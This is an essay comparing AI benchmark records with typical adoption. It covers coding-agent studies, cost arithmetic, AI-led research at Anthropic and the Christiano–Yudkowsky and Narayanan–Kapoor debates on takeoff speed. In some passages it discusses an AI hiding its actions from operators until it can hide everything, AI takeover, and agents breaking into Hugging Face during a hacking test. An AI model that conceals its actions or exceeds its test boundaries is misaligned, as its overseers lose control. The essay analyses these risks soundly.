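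Researchers disagree about why programmers' gains from AI grow over time, which affects how fast an average can move. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the gain held steady for months and then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the growth comes more from better models than from practice. If so, existing users benefit almost as soon as a new model arrives. However, a study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, which would make the average respond more slowly. The same study also tested a fake release date, in a month when no new model came out, and found an effect as large as those for the real dates. This is a good reason to distrust any argument that relies on output rising after a release.

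### What "uses AI" leaves out

Surveys show AI use spreading steadily among firms. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month, with the survey question unchanged. The series shows no rise like the one in benchmark records over the same months.

But the yes-or-no question is too coarse to detect most of what changed. A firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts an occasional letter with AI or AI writes nearly all its software. The company that He and colleagues studied would have answered yes throughout the ten months after its order, even as its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer and AI came to write about nine tenths of its pull requests. The question also can't show which model a firm uses, how often the model succeeds,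 or whether anyone would notice if the model were gone.

Public code shows the same gap between adopting a tool and relying on it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 16 to 23 per cent had adopted them. By February 2026 the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent. Around the same time, according to Demirer and colleagues, Claude Code accounted for just over 5 per cent of public commits. That figure understates AI's share, because it covers one tool and misses code that developers submit under their own names. Still, developers on a project that has adopted an agent can write most of its code by hand.

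In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. However, flat profits are weak evidence that AI isn't useful, because if every firm in an industry gets the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, and profits may not change.

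### Cheaper tokens and the cost of a finished task

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen extremely fast. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. What users care about, though, is the cost of a finished piece of work:

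cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attempt uses £1 of tokens, a person spends £10 worth of time checking it, and half of all attempts succeed. A finished task then costs £22. If tokens become 90 per cent cheaper, it costs £20.20, a saving of only 8 per cent. If the success rate instead rises to 80 per cent at the original token price, it costs £13.75. For work that needs careful checking, reliability can matter much more than the price of tokens.

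Users also respond to better and cheaper models by asking them to do more. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer at He and colleagues' company rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on AI per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. It rose even though prices fell because AI was doing a much larger part of the work by the end. Estimates of a task's cost can rise or fall depending on whether the researcher holds the task and method fixed or tracks what users do.

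### When one company changes everybody's model

So far the evidence fits the idea that typical practice changes slowly. But AI models, unlike most ships and aircraft, cost almost nothing to copy, and many people use a model through a service that one company controls. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, and OpenAI can change the model they use without any of them having to buy or install anything.

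In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT, with software that sent some questions to a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said a few days later that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 per cent.

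For free users, this was a jump in a measure of typical practice. They had been able to choose a reasoning model since the end of January 2025, but after six months fewer than one in a hundred did so on a given day. At that rate, the share would have taken more than three years to rise another six percentage points, but it did so within days. The change was that people no longer had to look for the better models, which had been available for months.

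Altman's figures come from OpenAI itself and from the first days after a launch, when curiosity was high. Changing the default also had a limited effect, since on a given day 93 per cent of free users still did not use a reasoning model. Many users complained about losing the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Businesses that build products on a model can often keep using an old version until the provider retires it.

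A new default model changes the quality of answers immediately, but it doesn't change what people ask, how well they check the answers or how quickly their colleagues can act on them. Similarly, fitting better engines to every ship in a fleet doesn't increase the amount of cargo the ports can handle. The average quality of an answer can therefore jump with little change in the average amount of finished work.

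Open models, which anyone can download and run, are another way that capability spreads. The best of them trail the best closed models by roughly four months, though the true lag may be longer, because the scores of Chinese open models fell sharply when Artificial Analysis moved to secret tasks. By comparison, about twenty years passed between the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first scheduled transatlantic aeroplane service. The four-month lag measures only when a capability becomes available, and anyone using the model still has to pay for the computers and fit it into their work.

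### AI inside the companies that build it

The companies that build the leading models fall between record performance and typical practice. Their staff often use new models before anyone else, with large budgets and unusual skill, so their experience is far from typical. But a figure that covers all of a company's work is still an average rather than a record.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If they are roughly right, average practice at the company changed a lot in six months, and much faster than at any of the firms surveyed by outsiders. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

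Simple arithmetic helps to reconcile a large share of the work with a modest gain in pace. If AI completed 26 per cent of the work in no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go faster by a factor of only

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

A doubling would require AI to speed up much of the remaining work as well.

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining the same question with access to some of Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with around 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of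 the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since a range that starts at 1.1 includes increases much smaller than a doubling. METR also measures pace by how fast Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks. This tracks the company's best scores and does not directly measure how much more its average researcher gets done.

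## Competing readings of a jump in AI records

People who accept the same benchmark scores and surveys still disagree about what a sudden jump in a record implies. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of AI, argued about this at length in 2021 when they debated "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University have since argued that society will take decades to absorb AI, whatever the models can do.

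### Christiano: the economy will show it

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano proposed using world economic output to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of 19 per cent a year for four years, whereas the recent rate of 3 to 4 per cent doubles output in about twenty years.

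Christiano expects the slow version because somebody can usually build a slightly worse system slightly earlier, and has good reason to sell it. If it is worth raising a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world without taking it over. He was not certain of this, and in a comment on the 2021 exchanges he gave a 30 per cent chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years.

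On his view, big jumps belong mostly to problems that few people are working on. His treatment of the board game Go shows how he handles an apparent exception. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four. By 2017 DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it was

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

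Christiano reduced his estimate of the jump to about ten years to allow for extra hardware and for a testing method that exaggerates differences. Ten years is just enough to count as a discontinuity. He attributes the jump to the change from lone programmers to a large laboratory, which can't happen again in a field that already attracts billions of dollars. The transport records give this explanation mixed support at best, since warship size jumped even though navies competed hard over it.

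Yudkowsky objects that economic output will give no warning. He thinks regulation holds back the economy more than a shortage of inventions does. For example, scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises a related problem that would exist even without regulation. If AI drives only a small part of the economy, that part can grow very fast for years before total growth rises noticeably. Suppose AI produces 0.1 per cent of output and this part triples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output would grow by about 3.2 per cent in the first year and 3.6 per cent in the second, but by 16 per cent in the fifth.

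| Year | AI's share of output | Growth of total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 7 | 64% | 78% |
| 8 | 84% | 129% |

This takeoff only just counts as slow by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling ends about two months before the one-year doubling begins. Anyone watching only total output would have noticed little until year four.

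Christiano can reply that a sector that triples every year is easy to see in that sector's own figures. He also predicted rising revenue and investment in AI, which are better early measures than world output. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach a value of under $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives at most $320 million by 2026. By then, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending about $8 million a year on Claude Code, assuming it had 800 developers at once, so forty such companies would spend as much as he forecast for the whole product. His forecast was probably far too low, but spending that rises month after month still seems to fit his account better than one in which a product goes from useless to essential overnight.

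### Yudkowsky: one system can be enough

Yudkowsky agrees that some averages are smooth, and gives world output as an example, because it adds up so many things with so many bottlenecks. He just doesn't think this protects anybody. What matters to him is the first system to cross some critical threshold, and he compares AI that improves AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases k more on average, and k is below 1, one starting neutron leads to a total of

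1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.999, the total is a thousand neutrons and the reaction dies out. If a slight change in the design raises k to 1.001, each generation is larger than the last, and after 10,000 generations it is about 22,000 times as large as the first.

He has other reasons to expect abrupt effects from gradual improvement. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting, so its behaviour might change suddenly even if its skill at hiding had grown steadily. The decisive system may also be a prototype that nobody ever sold. Heavy investment in a field can miss the part that turns out to matter, as in 1903, when the world spent a great deal on transport but very little of it went to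 the Wright brothers.

Christiano answers that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and will find the valuable abilities early. As for self-improvement, he asks why it should overtake human researchers only once it is enormously fast. If one system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He imagines AI doubling the speed of research, doubling it again six months later, then again after three months. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to

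6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Even on Christiano's "slow" account, there may be only about a year between when research speed first doubles and when it becomes too fast for humans to control events. He and his opponent disagree about whether there would be such a year at all.

Christiano also complains that Yudkowsky counts past surprises as support for his view but offers few predictions that could fail. The complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and most programmers adopted it. He did concede that if AI pushed world economic growth to 10 per cent a year, it would look like Christiano's forecast had come true.

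The narrower claim, that one system can be enough, doesn't depend on explosive self-improvement. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. Christiano treats them as the outer limit of what is plausible, because the Manhattan Project took years and a few per cent of American munitions spending. A jump within that limit could still cause a good deal of harm.

### A smooth curve that few people see

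One reader of Nuño Sempere's survey of 50 technologies objected that the distinction between smooth and sudden progress was close to useless for judging risk, because with enough archives and hindsight somebody can always find a variable that rose smoothly. The reader pointed out that coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve. The reader thought it better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups who had to make decisions about them, and gave the example of how progress in large ships looked from Tokugawa Japan.

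Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth curves, and that one of his discontinuities, radar, had upset the plans of German submarine commanders. This defends his survey but does not refute the general point. Scott Alexander describes a similar problem in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writing that progress may look smooth in hindsight on the right metric but not on the measures people cared about at the time. A curve is useful as a warning only to people who picked it beforehand and have time to act, so the chart of rocket speeds that foreshadowed the intercontinental missile did not help anyone who had never seen it.

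### Narayanan and Kapoor: effects wait for diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word is not meant as an insult. The essay divides progress into four stages, which *Lab vs. Life* sets out in a review: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations change their procedures, rules and habits to suit. The essay uses "diffusion" only for the last stage. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, match the stages with benchmarks, studies of how much AI helps people, surveys of use, and economic indicators. A jump in a benchmark record therefore shows a jump only in the first of these stages.

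Some of their evidence concerns what tests leave out. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, which tests recall of the law more than a lawyer's practical skills. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The essay also distinguishes how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The essay estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

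They argue that the speed of AI progress depends on how quickly developers get feedback. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because engineers have to test each version on real roads to find out what is wrong with it. If most useful work resembles driving more than chess, the AI systems in laboratories can't become much more capable than the ones people already use.

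*Lab vs. Life* gives several reasons why AI might spread faster than older technologies. A flexible enough system could adapt to existing jobs, so firms would not have to reorganise. New companies and lightly regulated countries could adopt it early and beat the cautious ones. Once an AI does a job well, its owner can make a million copies of it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

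Narayanan and Kapoor answer that mistakes do firms serious harm, so law, liability, customers and the fear of scandal slow down those that would like to hurry. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that the benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, even if AI is improving itself. They also admit that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation did not materialise. The chatbot harms seem to me hard to reconcile with a timescale of decades, since no organisation had to change its procedures first.

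O'Reilly, the technology publisher, cites the small share of ChatGPT users who chose reasoning models as further evidence that diffusion lags behind capability. But that share rose within days of OpenAI changing the default, so a company that controls the service can sometimes avoid this lag.

A theory that allows for both fast and slow adoption is hard to refute. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has named one observation that would change his mind: a general-purpose assistant that works without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Programmers now have something close to this in their own field, but their colleagues still have to review the code, so supporters and critics of the theory could both cite this as evidence.

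### A record as an early sign

The remaining view is that a record is an early sign of what ordinary users will get, after a lag that is shorter when a technology is easy to copy. Many people who follow benchmarks seem to assume this, though it has no famous advocate. The histories of transport and communication allow a rough test of it.

| Record | What later matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Western*, 1838 | The average emigrant's crossing | About 30 years |
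| Alcock and Brown, 1919 | The first transatlantic aeroplane service | 20 years |
| Alcock and Brown, 1919 | The mean speed of Atlantic passengers | 29 years |
| French test train, 1955 | The fastest scheduled train on wheels | 53 years |
| Atlantic cable, 1866 | The news that cotton merchants could read | Almost none |
| Concorde, 1973 | No airliner now in service | Still waiting |
| Laboratory fibre, 2011 | A working Atlantic cable | 7 years |
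| OpenAI's o3 demonstration, 2024 | A commercial model at 49 cents a task | 11 months |

AI's 11-month lag and the 29-year lag end at different points. A commercial model that anyone can buy corresponds to the first aeroplane service or the working cable, so the fair comparison is with the lags of 20 and 7 years. AI's lag is still much shorter, as the copying argument predicts. The cotton merchants, who could all read the same cabled price, are the best historical case for that argument. Nobody has measured how much longer the average user takes to get the same results.

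One objection to this view is that the lag between a record and ordinary service has ranged from nothing to more than half a century, which gives a forecaster very little to work with. Concorde also shows that ordinary service may never follow. The best reply is to ask what made the record exceptional. If it was the cost of computing, the barrier may fall quickly. The price of matching o3's score of 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 dropped about 400-fold in those 11 months. If a company is withholding a model because it is dangerous, cheaper computing won't make it available. If there is little demand, as with very fast and expensive flights, typical practice may never catch up with the record.

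### Three outcomes

These views conflict less when they are applied to a specific outcome. It helps to ask how many systems or users the outcome needs, who decides on deployment, and how long the remaining lag is likely to be. The table gives a metric for each of three outcomes and an observation that would count against each view.

| | Wages across an economy | A serious cyberattack | Faster AI research |
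|---|---|---|---|
| Metric to watch | Median pay and employment in jobs that use AI heavily, compared with similar jobs that don't | The best result by any system, released or not, in realistic tests of attack | The median time from idea to finished experiment in one laboratory |
| Against Christiano | Pay shifts abruptly while AI revenue is still small | A disaster comes without years of smaller AI attacks before it | Research goes from normal speed to many times faster within weeks |
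| Against Yudkowsky | AI transforms pay and output gradually over a decade | Many groups hold very capable systems for years, and damage rises slowly | The pace doubles several times over some years, at several laboratories together |
| Against Narayanan and Kapoor | Most exposed jobs change within two or three years of a new capability | An unreleased system does great damage despite ordinary defences | A laboratory masters messy practical work without feedback from users |
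| Against the early-sign view | Cheap models match professionals for ten years and pay doesn't respond | Test results rise for years and attacks get no worse | Scores on research tasks rise and experiments take as long as before |

AI has to reach many users before it raises wages, and thousands of employers control how fast it spreads. On the essay's figures, AI makes at most 3.5 per cent of working hours 25 per cent more productive, for an overall gain of just under 0.9 per cent. A new model that doubled the benefit in those same hours would add another 0.9 points, while spreading the old model to a fifth of all hours would bring the total gain to 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits wages best, and a benchmark record is a poor guide to them. Average pay is a poor guide too, because it can rise when firms stop hiring beginners and the lowest salaries drop out of the figures,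 so employment should be reported alongside median pay.

A cyberattack may need only one system, and the person who decides to use it may be a criminal, a government or a laboratory running a test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. If Narayanan and Kapoor count a test that can reach outside computers as deployment, then deployment can begin before a system has customers, and their timetable is much less reassuring.

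Diffusion still matters here, because it changes the number of people who might try. If each group with a capable system has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, and the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of n groups does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with a thousand. The record shows when the risk begins, but the risk grows largely because the technology spreads to more groups. A software fix protects people only once they install it, and an attacker needs only one computer that nobody has updated. Defence therefore depends on typical practice, while attack can depend on the frontier.

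Faster AI research falls in between. A single impressive demonstration isn't enough, because most of a laboratory's staff must work differently. But one management controls their tools, computing and access to unreleased models, so the lag could be weeks. Christiano suggested another useful measure, how fast the computing needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

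If METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace holds up, it modestly supports Christiano, who predicted a stage at which AI speeds up research without running away. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expects useful precursors but denies that we can judge from them how close the threshold is. Several more doublings spread over some years would be much harder for him to explain. Outsiders may not be able to check, because the laboratories hold the records of how long their experiments take.
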